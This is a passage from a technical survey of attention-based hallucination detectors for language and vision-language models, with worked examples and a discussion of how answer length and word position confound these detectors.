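| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.78–0.80 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 0.77–0.95 |

The TruthfulQA figures come from a sample of only 216 questions. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the method scores 0.78, against 0.71 for TOHA, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity. But van Dijk copied the other methods' figures from Bazarova and colleagues, so those methods may have been scored on different answers and labels. Perplexity also needs no labelled answers, so the method's advantage over it could come partly from the labels rather than from attention.

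Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients slightly raised detection AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.858 to 0.872. The information must be spread over many heads that partly duplicate each other, so a large coefficient doesn't identify an "uncertainty head". Using the highest divergence in the answer instead of the average lowered AUROC to 0.795, so the signal doesn't come from a single token either.

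### Trained uncertainty heads

With enough labels, a detector can use the attention weights directly instead of a hand-made statistic. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) train "uncertainty quantification heads", which are small separate transformers of one or two layers rather than attention heads. They run alongside the language model and leave its output unchanged.

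For each token, the detector takes as input the attention weight on each of the last one to five tokens, from every head in every layer, and the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. It then estimates the probability that a particular claim in the answer is false, such as the claim that a singer won 20 Grammy awards.

To get training data, Shelmanov and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 3,300 prompts asking for biographies. GPT-4o split the responses into individual claims and labelled each one. The labels were about 90% accurate and cost roughly $100. The table gives AUPRC for detecting false claims when the detector was trained only on biographies. "Refined claim probability" is a version of claim probability meant to exclude uncertainty about wording, and SAPLMA is a detector trained on hidden states.

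| Detector | Needs labels | Biographies | Movies | Books | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | 0.291 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| Claim probability | No | 0.412 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| Refined claim probability | No | 0.496 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.536 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.350 |
| Lookback Lens | Yes | 0.557 | 0.254 | 0.259 | 0.257 |
| Uncertainty head | Yes | 0.660 | 0.466 | 0.395 | 0.340 |

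This is a much larger gain over token probability than RAUQ achieves on questions, and it carries over to other subjects and languages. With Gemma-2-9B, a detector trained on English biographies had an AUPRC of 0.56 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.44 for the best score that uses no labels and 0.23 for guessing. The extra running time was 5%.

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector on different inputs, which helps separate the value of attention from the value of a better classifier. On held-out biographies, attention weights alone gave an AUPRC of 0.617, lookback ratios 0.609 and hidden states 0.582. Adding token probabilities to the attention weights raised the AUPRC to 0.642, but adding hidden states as well lowered it to 0.589, apparently because a detector that uses them soon overfits. Lookback ratios do nearly as well as attention weights with the same classifier,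 so most of the detector's advantage over Lookback Lens seems to come from its larger classifier.

The same work partly supports RAUQ. The correlation between a head's weight on the previous token and the presence of a false claim was negligible for most heads and moderate for a few. Some of these correlations were negative, as RAUQ assumes, but others were positive, so in some heads attention to the previous token rises at errors. The two papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

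### Errors about the world and errors against a source

The best method seems to depend on the kind of error. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested six open models on separate datasets for each kind. For errors about the world, it used questions based on Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist, where the model should admit it doesn't know. For errors judged against a source, it used passages that lack the answer, contradict themselves or contradict common knowledge.

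Methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy, detected errors about the world well but generally failed to detect errors about what a source says. This may be because a model that lacks a fact invents a different one each time. A model that misreads a passage, or overrides it with something it learned in training, may give the same wrong answer in every sample.

Hajji and colleagues found a modified RAUQ more suitable for detecting errors relative to a source text. It keeps the recurrence but replaces the attention weight on the previous token with the average weight on the input tokens. The modified score therefore partly measures grounding in the input, so its advantage on these errors is expected. However, each error type had its own datasets, so some of the difference could come from the texts rather than the type of error.

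Another of their variants averages the attention to all earlier tokens, which is harder to justify. Each row of weights sums to 1, so a token's attention to earlier tokens totals 1 minus its attention to itself, and the average is that total divided by the number of earlier tokens. The average therefore doesn't change when attention moves from a relevant passage to an irrelevant one, but it falls when the prompt is longer.

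A customer service system that answers some questions from a manual and others from memory may therefore need two different scores.

### Three scores from one attention map

The methods so far use single rows of weights, or single weights within a row. LLM-Check, LapEigvals and SinkProbe compute their scores from the whole map of each head. They come from different ideas but are closely related, as a small example shows. Suppose a head has the following map for "Lisbon is warm", where each of the first three rows contains the weights one token gives to the others.

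| | Lisbon | is | warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon gives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| is gives | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| warm gives | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Sink score** | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Self-attention** | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Laplacian eigenvalue** | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

**LLM-Check**, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses only the weights that tokens give to themselves. These lie on the diagonal of the map. For a layer with *H* heads and a text of *T* tokens, the score is

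$$\frac{1}{HT} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln a^{h}_{ii}$$

For the single head above, the score is (ln 1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1)/3, or −1.30. A low score is meant as a warning. The formula comes from the determinant of the map. A causal map has only zeros above the diagonal, because no token can attend to a later one, and the determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The logarithm of that product is the sum in the formula.

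**The sink score** of a token is the average weight it receives from all tokens that can attend to it, including itself:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1} \sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}$$

A token's sink score is the average of its column in the attention map, leaving out the zeros above the diagonal. "Lisbon" receives attention weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so its sink score is 0.8.

**The Laplacian eigenvalues** come from graph theory. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as links between them. They suspected that hallucinations come with bottlenecks in the flow of information, which the eigenvalues of a network's Laplacian matrix can help to reveal. Their Laplacian is

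$$L = D - A$$

where *A* is the attention map and *D* is a matrix with the average weight each token receives on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal entries of *D* are thus the sink scores.

An eigenvalue of *L* is a number λ for which the determinant of $L - \lambda I$ is zero, where *I* is the identity matrix. Since *A* has only zeros above the diagonal and *D* has entries only on it, *L* is triangular too. The determinant is then a simple product:

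$$\det(L - \lambda I) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \left(L_{ii} - \lambda\right)$$

It is zero exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_i = L_{ii} = s_i - a_{ii}$$

Each eigenvalue of a causal map is therefore a token's sink score minus its attention to itself, as the last row of the table shows, so computing the eigenvalues doesn't require solving an eigenvalue problem. The result also makes the bottleneck explanation less convincing, because each eigenvalue depends only on how much attention a token receives on average and how much it gives to itself, not on which later tokens attend to it.

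LapEigvals, the detector in the 2025 paper, takes the 5 to 100 largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and feeds them to a logistic regression. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across three models and six sets of questions. It beat a regression on the logarithms of self-attention in 17 of the 18 comparisons, so the attention a token receives from other tokens adds information.

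### SinkProbe

If the eigenvalues are sink scores minus another term, a detector can use the sink scores directly. SinkProbe (Binkowski et al., 2026) sorts each head's sink scores, keeps the largest few and fits a logistic regression to them, ignoring which tokens they belong to.

SinkProbe was tested on Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The seven datasets cover trivia and other factual questions, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and mathematics problems. SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896 and was the highest of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

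But the margins were small. In 22 of those 23 cases, it beat the next best method by at most 2.2%, often less than the variation between test splits. A developer who already runs LapEigvals or lookback ratios with a fitted classifier would gain little by switching. The comparison also includes only attention-based methods, so it doesn't show whether any of them improves on token probability.

SinkProbe needs only a few sink scores per head. Performance rose clearly between using the two largest scores and using the five largest, and was at or near its best with fewer than ten. The largest score usually belongs to the marker that opens the text, while lower-ranked scores increasingly belong to tokens in the answer, especially on arithmetic. A token near the end of a text has few tokens after it, so its average depends heavily on its attention to itself, and the last token's sink score consists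 entirely of this self-attention. SinkProbe may therefore partly measure self-attention at the end of the answer rather than attention that collects on a sink.

Since many sinks hardly affect a head's output, it isn't obvious why they should predict errors. Binkowski and colleagues refitted the regression with a penalty that kept only 1% to 4% of the sink scores. At the tokens the regression relied on, they compared the length of the heads' output vectors between hallucinated and correct answers. On two datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, the difference in length was greatest in the middle layers, where the regression also put most of its weight. They conclude that the detector mainly uses sinks that receive high attention and have long value vectors, and so can change what the model computes.

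The pattern doesn't hold in every layer. Sink scores correlate with hallucination, but the paper states that this doesn't show cause, and nobody had yet changed the sinks to see whether the errors change too. Something else, such as a hard question, could affect both the sink scores and the errors.

They also argue that earlier detectors work because they implicitly measure sinks. For the Laplacian eigenvalues, this follows from the formula. The link is looser for LLM-Check, because low self-attention means only that the weight went to other tokens, possibly many ordinary ones rather than one sink. For lookback ratios, they say that no algebraic relation exists.

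### Spectral scores and the direction of attention

Transposing an attention map swaps its rows and columns, which keeps the weight of every link but reverses the direction in which information flows. If the attention weight from "warm" to "Lisbon" is 0.6 in the original, the weight from "Lisbon" to "warm" is 0.6 in the transpose.

A spectral score summarises a matrix by its eigenvalues or singular values. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, prove that many spectral scores are the same for an attention map and its transpose. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The theorem covers every score computed from the singular values of a suitably rescaled attention map, as well as scores that use the eigenvalues of the average of the map and its transpose.

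The smallest example from Dahlem and colleagues has two tokens. In one attention map, the second token takes information from the first, and in the other, the reverse happens. Both maps have singular values of 1 and 0, so no score based on singular values can distinguish them. Dahlem and colleagues call this orientation blindness. The scores can still reflect how lopsided a map is, but not in which direction.

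They list LLM-Check and LapEigvals among the blind methods. This is clearly right for LLM-Check, because transposing an attention map (swapping its rows and columns) leaves the diagonal unchanged. For LapEigvals, it depends on which matrix one transposes. Transposing the finished Laplacian leaves its eigenvalues the same, but transposing the attention map in the example above changes the column averages from 0.80, 0.25 and 0.10 to 1, 0.50 and 0.33, and the eigenvalues change with them. Sink scores change in the same way.

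The theorem also matters less for ordinary language models than its wording suggests. These models write from left to right, so later tokens always take information from earlier ones. The reversed map never occurs, and a detector never has to distinguish it from the original. The limit is more serious for models like BERT, where tokens attend in both directions.

The experiments of Dahlem and colleagues fit this view, though they tested how asymmetric a map is, not the direction of the asymmetry. With length controlled, the amount of asymmetry predicted hallucinations only weakly for most models and datasets, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.63. The AUROC was much higher in two cases, 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.78 on Flan-T5, but the Pythia result did not recur on larger modern models.

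### What labelled answers add

LLM-Check allows the clearest comparison between scores with and without labels, because the same quantity can be used either way. In the LapEigvals tests by Binkowski and colleagues, averaging it over all heads gave an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.59. Keeping the heads separate and fitting a regression to labelled answers raised the AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.85. In the later SinkProbe tests, AUROC was 0.64 to 0.77 without labels and 0.72 to 0.86 with them. The unlabelled score thus varied a lot between the two sets of tests, even though they shared many models and datasets, while the fitted score was fairly steady.

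LLM-Check performs poorly partly because it averages over the prompt as well as the answer. When Vazhentsev and colleagues restricted it to the answer's tokens, its average PRR on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.05 to 0.16. Choosing heads as RAUQ does raised it to 0.20, half of RAUQ's 0.40.

A more basic problem is that anyone using a score without labels must decide in advance whether high or low values are a warning, and the right choice can differ between models and datasets. LLM-Check treats low self-attention as a warning, but in Jalilifard and colleagues' results for Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, high self-attention was the warning.

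Dahlem and colleagues found a similar reversal between datasets. They measured conductance, which is low when the tokens can be split into two groups with little attention between them. Hallucinated answers in HaluEval, a general benchmark, tended to have low conductance, so attention was too concentrated. Those in MedHallu, a medical benchmark, tended to have high conductance, so attention was too diffuse. A monitor that treats low or high conductance as the sign of hallucination based on one dataset would do worse than guessing on the other. The researchers estimate that 50 to 100 labelled examples are enough to choose between low and high and to set the threshold.

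Averaging over heads can also erase the signal. In the same tests, entropy averaged over heads differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between factual and hallucinated answers on HaluEval. Van Dijk's divergence is computed from the same entropy but keeps the heads separate and uses labels, and it predicts errors well on other datasets.

Labels take work to collect, and a detector trained on them may also depend on the task they came from. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with seven trained detectors on ten datasets. They trained each detector either on the task it was tested on or on all the other datasets. The table gives average PRR with Llama-3.1-8B for two of the seven. Sheeps, which uses hidden states, did best on new tasks.

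| Score | Trained on the same task | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Sheeps | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RAUQ (no training) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Answer probability (no training) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On new tasks, answer probability alone did better on average than all seven trained detectors. The uncertainty heads of Shelmanov and colleagues transferred much better, but mostly to similar tasks. After training on descriptions of people, they checked single claims in descriptions of cities or films. They also beat the scores that need no labels on two sets of short questions, but Shelmanov and colleagues leave summaries and translation to future work. Answer probability or RAUQ is the safer choice for a new task until someone tests a trained detector on it.

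## Checking a score against answer length and word position

Answer length and word position can both make an attention score look better than it is. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, any number that rises with length will separate the two. Similarly, any number that rises from word to word will seem to detect hallucinated objects if they tend to come late in an image description. These correlations may not hold on the next task, and where they do, a developer could count tokens instead of computing the attention score.

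### How length changes an attention statistic

LLM-Check averages the logarithm of the weight that each token gives itself. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. Token *i* then gives itself a weight of 1/*i*, and the average over a text of *n* tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{i} = -\frac{\ln(n!)}{n}$$

LLM-Check's attention score is the average log of the weight each token gives itself. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, the score is about −1.5 for a 10-token text and −3.6 for a 100-token text. LLM-Check treats a low score as a warning, so the longer text looks more suspicious even though the head does the same thing in both. The first token's sink score, which is the average weight it receives, also falls from 0.29 to 0.05 between the two texts.

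Real heads don't attend evenly, so the size of the effect varies and a fixed correction can easily remove too much or too little. Dahlem and colleagues found that an eigenvalue statistic on GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing it by the square root of the length overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.61. Averages of token-level uncertainty, such as perplexity, are less affected by length, because adding tokens makes an average steadier without systematically raising or lowering it.

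### Length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well length alone predicts errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three standard datasets, and simple measures such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length matched or beat much more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. The detectors used output probabilities, repeated sampling or hidden states rather than attention maps, but an attention statistic that varies with length would also benefit from the link between length and errors.

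Part of the advantage can come from the labels. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and count anything below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is the single word "Paris" and a model's answer has *n* words including "Paris", the overlap score is 2/(*n* + 1). A five-word answer gets 0.33 and counts as right, but a six-word answer gets 0.29 and counts as a hallucination, although it also names the right city. Any score that rises with length will therefore appear to detect hallucinations, even when the longer answers are correct.

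*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE labels and labels from GPT-4o-mini with human judgements on 200 answers, which included many where the two methods disagreed. The agreement score was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini. Switching to the better labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.85 to 0.58 in the worst case, Mistral on questions from Google searches. (The paper's headline figure of 45.9% for this drop divides it by the lower number. As a share of the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.)

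Better labels don't help if the right and wrong answers really differ in length. On samples of 300 answers each, Dahlem and colleagues used length alone to detect hallucinations and got an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The correlation between length and hallucination is 0.70 on HaluEval but −0.21 on MedHallu, so a rule that flags long answers would seem to work very well on HaluEval and would probably mislead on MedHallu.

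### Length-controlled AUROC

To find out what a score adds once length is known, Dahlem and colleagues compare only answers of similar length. They sort the answers by length and divide them into groups of equal size. They use as few groups as possible, provided that each has at least 25 pairs of one wrong and one right answer and that score and length hardly correlate within any group. In each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and keep only the difference between the actual and the predicted score. They then compute an AUROC for each group and take a weighted average:

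$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{LC}} = \sum_b w_b \, \text{AUROC}_b \qquad w_b = \frac{n_b^{\text{wrong}}\, n_b^{\text{right}}}{\sum_c n_c^{\text{wrong}}\, n_c^{\text{right}}}$$

Here $n_b^{\text{wrong}}$ and $n_b^{\text{right}}$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in group *b*. Each group's weight reflects how many pairs of one wrong and one right answer can be compared within it.

Suppose 20 of 100 short answers and 80 of 100 long answers are wrong, and a score is 1 for every long answer and 0 for every short one. In the 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer scores higher 6,400 times, lower 400 times and the same 3,200 times. Ties count as half, so the ordinary AUROC is 0.80. Within each length group every pair is a tie, so the length-controlled AUROC is 0.50.

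Answer length can itself be evidence of an error, because a model that lacks a fact may ramble. Controlling for length also removes this evidence, so a score with a low length-controlled AUROC may still predict errors, but it adds little for someone who already knows the length.

In experiments by Dahlem and colleagues, controlling for answer length lowered AUROC by up to 0.28. The drop was about 0.09 for hidden-state features and close to zero for the entropy of the output probabilities. Statistics built on conductance, a measure of how freely attention connects different parts of a text, kept a length-controlled AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, so attention maps do contain information about errors beyond answer length. On HaluEval, the range was 0.66 to 0.79 for five more recent models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, where the median answer is only 10 tokens long, every method performed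 close to chance.

These figures make the scores look somewhat better than they are. For each score, Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to choose whether high or low values count as a warning, so no result can fall below 0.5. Their models also read answers supplied by the benchmark instead of writing their own. HaluEval also has few right and wrong answers of similar length to compare, because nearly all of its shortest answers are right and nearly all of its longest are wrong. A group of 100 answers with only one right answer gives 99 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, while an evenly split group gives 2,500, so the HaluEval results depend mostly on answers of medium length.

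Low conductance is the warning sign on HaluEval, but high conductance is the warning sign on MedHallu. This reversal also needs to be interpreted with care. When the answers were ranked by conductance and split into thirds, the lowest third contained 47.5% of the hallucinations on HaluEval, and the highest third contained 45.1% on MedHallu. Each third would contain about 33% if conductance were unrelated to errors. But the link between length and errors also reverses between these datasets, so any length effect that survived the controls could produce the same pattern. Even within a dataset, the link between conductance and errors had the same direction at all lengths in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

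### Simpson's paradox in attention to images

Word position can do more than inflate a score. It can reverse the apparent relationship between attention and errors. Suppose a model's image descriptions name 100 real and 100 hallucinated objects, and attention to the image falls as a description gets longer:

| Place in the description | Real objects | Attention to image | Hallucinated objects | Attention to image |
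|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.32 |
| Late | 20 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.12 |
| All | 100 | 0.26 | 100 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones both early and late in the answer, but less overall, because most of them come late, when attention is low for every word. This is Simpson's paradox. If every word has exactly its group's value, a detector that flags low attention has an AUROC of 0.64 on all 200 words. Among early words alone, or late words alone, its AUROC is 0, because it ranks every real object as more likely to be hallucinated than every hallucinated one.

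In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real data. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs and measured attention to the image in layers 5 to 18, the layers SVAR uses. Averaged over all positions, real objects got more attention than hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues had reported. But for most individual positions, hallucinated objects got at least as much attention as real ones.

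Repeated mentions are a second confounder. A model attends more to the image when it first names an object than when it mentions the object again. Models often mention real objects more than once, but most hallucinated objects only once. At any given position, mentions of real objects therefore include more repeats, which lowers their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Average image attention in these layers is thus a very weak indicator of whether an object is in the image.

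The average hides differences between layers, though. In the first ten layers, attention to the image fell quickly and hardly differed between real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten, it stayed fairly steady and was sometimes higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones.

### Separating surface facts from internal signals

A detector that takes word position as an extra input might rely on it and learn little from the model's internals. HaloProbe, built by Zohrabi and colleagues, avoids this by training two networks separately.

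The first network estimates the probability *f* that an object is real from about 4,100 numbers. Nearly all of them describe how strongly and how widely each of the model's 1,024 heads attends to the image, at the object word and at the next step. The rest are the surface facts (position, number of mentions, and whether this is the first mention) and three measures of the model's confidence. The training data are resampled so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common for every combination of surface facts. Position then predicts nothing by itself, so the network has to learn from the internal signals.

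The second network sees only position and the number of mentions. It estimates the probability *g* that an object is real from the original, unbalanced data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals give *f* = 0.6. The combined probability is then 0.93 for an early word with *g* = 0.9 and 0.50 for a late word with *g* = 0.4. The internal evidence is the same for both words, and a developer can see how much of the difference comes from position.

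HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on three older vision-language models. Zohrabi and colleagues then removed parts of it in two experiments. In one, they measured how well it detected hallucinated objects. In the other, they used it to correct descriptions and counted how many still contained a hallucinated object.

| Version of HaloProbe | Detection AUROC | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
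|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.935 | 19.4% |
| Without attention features | 0.828 | 22.0% |
| Without surface facts | 0.921 | 36.1% |
| One network instead of two | – | 25.8% |
| Surface facts only | 0.817 | – |
| No correction | – | 52.2% |

In the correction experiment, removing the surface facts hurts far more than removing the attention features, but in the detection experiment the attention features matter much more. One possible reason is that the last column counts only the hallucinated objects that remain, so a detector without attention features could get a good result there by deleting most objects that come late, including real ones. AUROC would penalise this, so the detection experiment is probably the better guide to what attention adds. It also gives a blind baseline of 0.817 from surface facts alone.

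Two further tests changed the positions of the test words. When the words were resampled so that position no longer predicted the label, the first network's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, which is good evidence that head-level attention and confidence contain information that position doesn't explain. The second, harder test reversed the usual pattern by taking hallucinated objects from positions 10 to 30 and real ones from positions 110 to 130. The complete detector was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for one trained in the ordinary way and 50% for guessing. Separating the surface facts helped, but the detector was still unreliable under this reversal.

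### Position against seven published detectors

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined how much of existing detectors' success comes from word position. They tested seven detectors on descriptions of 5,000 photographs by six models. Two detectors use only the model's output: the negative log-probability of the word, and the entropy of the probabilities over all possible words. Three use internal vectors. Internal confidence measures how strongly the image's vectors point to the object's name, while Contextual Lens and GLSim measure how similar the word's vector is to those of the image. The last two are SVAR, which sums attention to the image, and PAS, which sums attention to the words already written. The study scores only the first mention of each object.

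The blind baseline is the word's position in the description, counted in tokens. A second version divides that position by the description's length, so it can be computed only once the description is complete. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL2-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.665 | 0.643 | 0.654 | 0.703 |
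| Output entropy | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.825 | 0.685 | 0.658 | 0.673 | 0.719 |
| Internal confidence | 0.748 | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.691 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.762 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.823 | 0.793 | 0.867 | 0.674 | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.732 |
| GLSim | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.647 | 0.792 | 0.802 | 0.795 |
| SVAR | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.813 |
| PAS | 0.834 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.749 | 0.812 |
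| Position | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.722 | 0.797 |
| Position ÷ length | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.887 | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.727 | 0.805 |

On both LLaVA models, position divided by length beats all seven detectors, although it uses neither the image nor the word itself. Plain position scores 0.834 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the 0.817 that HaloProbe got from surface facts alone on that model. On the three models on the right, SVAR scores 0.04 to 0.05 higher than plain position, so it may contain some information beyond position on those models.

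A word's position in the answer affects both attention scores. Suppose the prompt has 600 tokens, 576 of them from the image, and a head attends evenly to everything. When the model has written 10 tokens, their share of the attention is 0.02 and the image's is 0.94. After 100 tokens, the shares are 0.14 and 0.82. PAS has risen and SVAR has fallen, which the detectors treat as signs of hallucination, though only the number of tokens has changed. This would also explain why Hoang-Xuan and colleagues could detect missing objects from attention to a fixed instruction almost as well as with PAS.

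### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens scores all had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with word position. But a good detector's scores would also correlate with position if hallucinations do come late. Chen and colleagues therefore changed word position directly. They took objects from the fifth sentence of a description or later, deleted every sentence before the object's own, and recomputed the scores.

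Deleting sentences moves the word forward, but it also removes what they said. In a second test, they replaced the earlier sentences with filler of about the same length that would fit any picture, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. This removes the content but keeps the position. The share of the drop that is due to position is then

$$\frac{\text{drop after deletion} - \text{drop after replacement}}{\text{drop after deletion}}$$

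For example, if deletion lowers a score by 1.00 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the drop from deletion. Chen and colleagues found that share for SVAR, 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSim and about 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal confidence didn't change, because it depends only on the image's vectors. Log-probability moved the other way, making words look more suspicious without the earlier text, probably because they were harder to predict.

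These percentages measure how much a score changes when a word moves, not how much of the score's accuracy comes from position. But they show that SVAR and PAS would give the same object a very different score if the model had mentioned it earlier.

### Removing the image

To test whether the scores depend on the picture, Chen and colleagues replaced each photograph with a plain grey image, kept the original description and labels, and computed the scores again. If they do, their AUPRC should fall to the guessing level, because the grey image doesn't show which objects were in the photograph.

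Without an image, log-probability, output entropy and internal confidence fell to chance or below at detecting hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Contextual Lens and GLSim ended slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS performed about as well as they did with the image, even though SVAR is meant to measure how much a word relies on the image.

The grey image also helps explain why internal detectors usually beat output probabilities. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model would still predict each hallucinated object when given the grey image. If so, the error probably came from associations in language, such as that between "fork" and "plate". On these errors, every internal detector had a higher AUPRC than the two output-based ones, by 0.12 to 0.24. On errors that depended on the image, the output-based detectors did about as well as the internal ones, and better than some by up to 0.11.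 These internal detectors would therefore be of little added use to someone concerned mainly with a model misreading the picture.

### Asking for small objects first

Position may predict hallucinations because models tend to start with large, obvious objects and end with small ones, which are harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues broke this link by asking the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Such a request is realistic, for instance in software that describes scenes to blind people. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly scored objects that appeared in both the usual description and the new one.

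With one line of the prompt changed, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its descriptions. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, behind internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. Word position did no better than output probabilities. A developer who had chosen PAS for its high AUROC on ordinary descriptions would have found it nearly useless after this change.

### Exceptions among newer models

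The results are less clear for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. Moving a word changed the detectors' scores less, and asking for small objects first reduced the performance of SVAR and PAS less. With the grey image, SVAR performed worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as did PAS on InternVL2, so these scores depend partly on the image.

A second set of photographs, Objects365, gives stronger evidence. Qwen3-VL's hallucinations no longer came reliably late in its answers there, and word position predicted them with an AUROC of only 0.57. SVAR still reached 0.72, so it must reflect something other than position.

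Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. Word position was again competitive (0.78 and 0.76). SVAR depended less on the image in Qwen3.5 than in the older Qwen3-VL, so newer versions don't always do better. Whether an attention score works for the right reason depends on both the model and the score, so a developer has to repeat the tests after changing either.

All of these models are small and open, and the study covers only objects in image descriptions. It labels hallucinations by matching words against a list of what is in each photograph, which can mislabel some words. For example, if a description of an empty park calls it a great place for people to relax, the method counts "people" as a hallucination. Remarks like this often come at the end of a description, so these mistakes could make position look like a better predictor of hallucinations than it is. To check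 this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 filter out words that didn't refer to objects in the scene. This removed 10% to 15% of the objects for some models but didn't change the findings.

### What the detectors add to position

The remaining question is whether the detectors add anything to position when a classifier can use both. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to position and then added the detectors in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC was as follows:

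| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position, SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + Log-probability and output entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added no clear gain over position alone. Every group added after them gave a clear gain, including the two output-based scores. Those scores are among the weakest detectors when used alone, but they help here because their errors differ from those of the other detectors. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position, while the output-based scores added less. A detector's AUROC when used alone does not reliably predict how much it adds to a combination.

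### Controls for a new score

The first two of these controls need no extra runs of the model, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

1. Compare the score with a blind baseline that gets the same help. The baseline should use answer length, word position and the number of mentions. If the score comes from a classifier fitted to labelled answers, the baseline needs the same classifier and the same labels. Then fit both together and report the gain over the baseline. If there is hardly any gain, use the baseline as the monitor.

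2. Compute AUROC among answers of similar length, or words at similar positions. Decide on other data whether high or low values count as a warning, and report how many right and wrong cases each group contains. If the groups contain almost only one kind, the dataset can't separate the score from length.

3. Change the length or position without changing what matters. For words, delete the earlier sentences and separately replace them with filler of equal length. For whole answers, add a neutral sentence that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and check that the score stays about the same.

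4. If the score is meant to measure grounding, rescore the original answers with a blank image or an unrelated document as the source. AUROC should fall to about 0.5.

5. Test the score where the usual pattern is absent or reversed, for example on long right answers and short wrong ones, or on descriptions that start with small objects. These cases may be rare in the original data, so the developer may have to create them with a different prompt.

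## Errors made while attending to the right evidence

A grounding score can pass all of these controls and still miss an error, because a model can attend to the right part of its source and then give the wrong answer. For example, a model asked for the total on a photographed receipt may attend to the line with the total but misread the amount. The score would correctly be high because the model attended to the right line, so it would not help catch the mistake.

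### Attention to marked evidence in images

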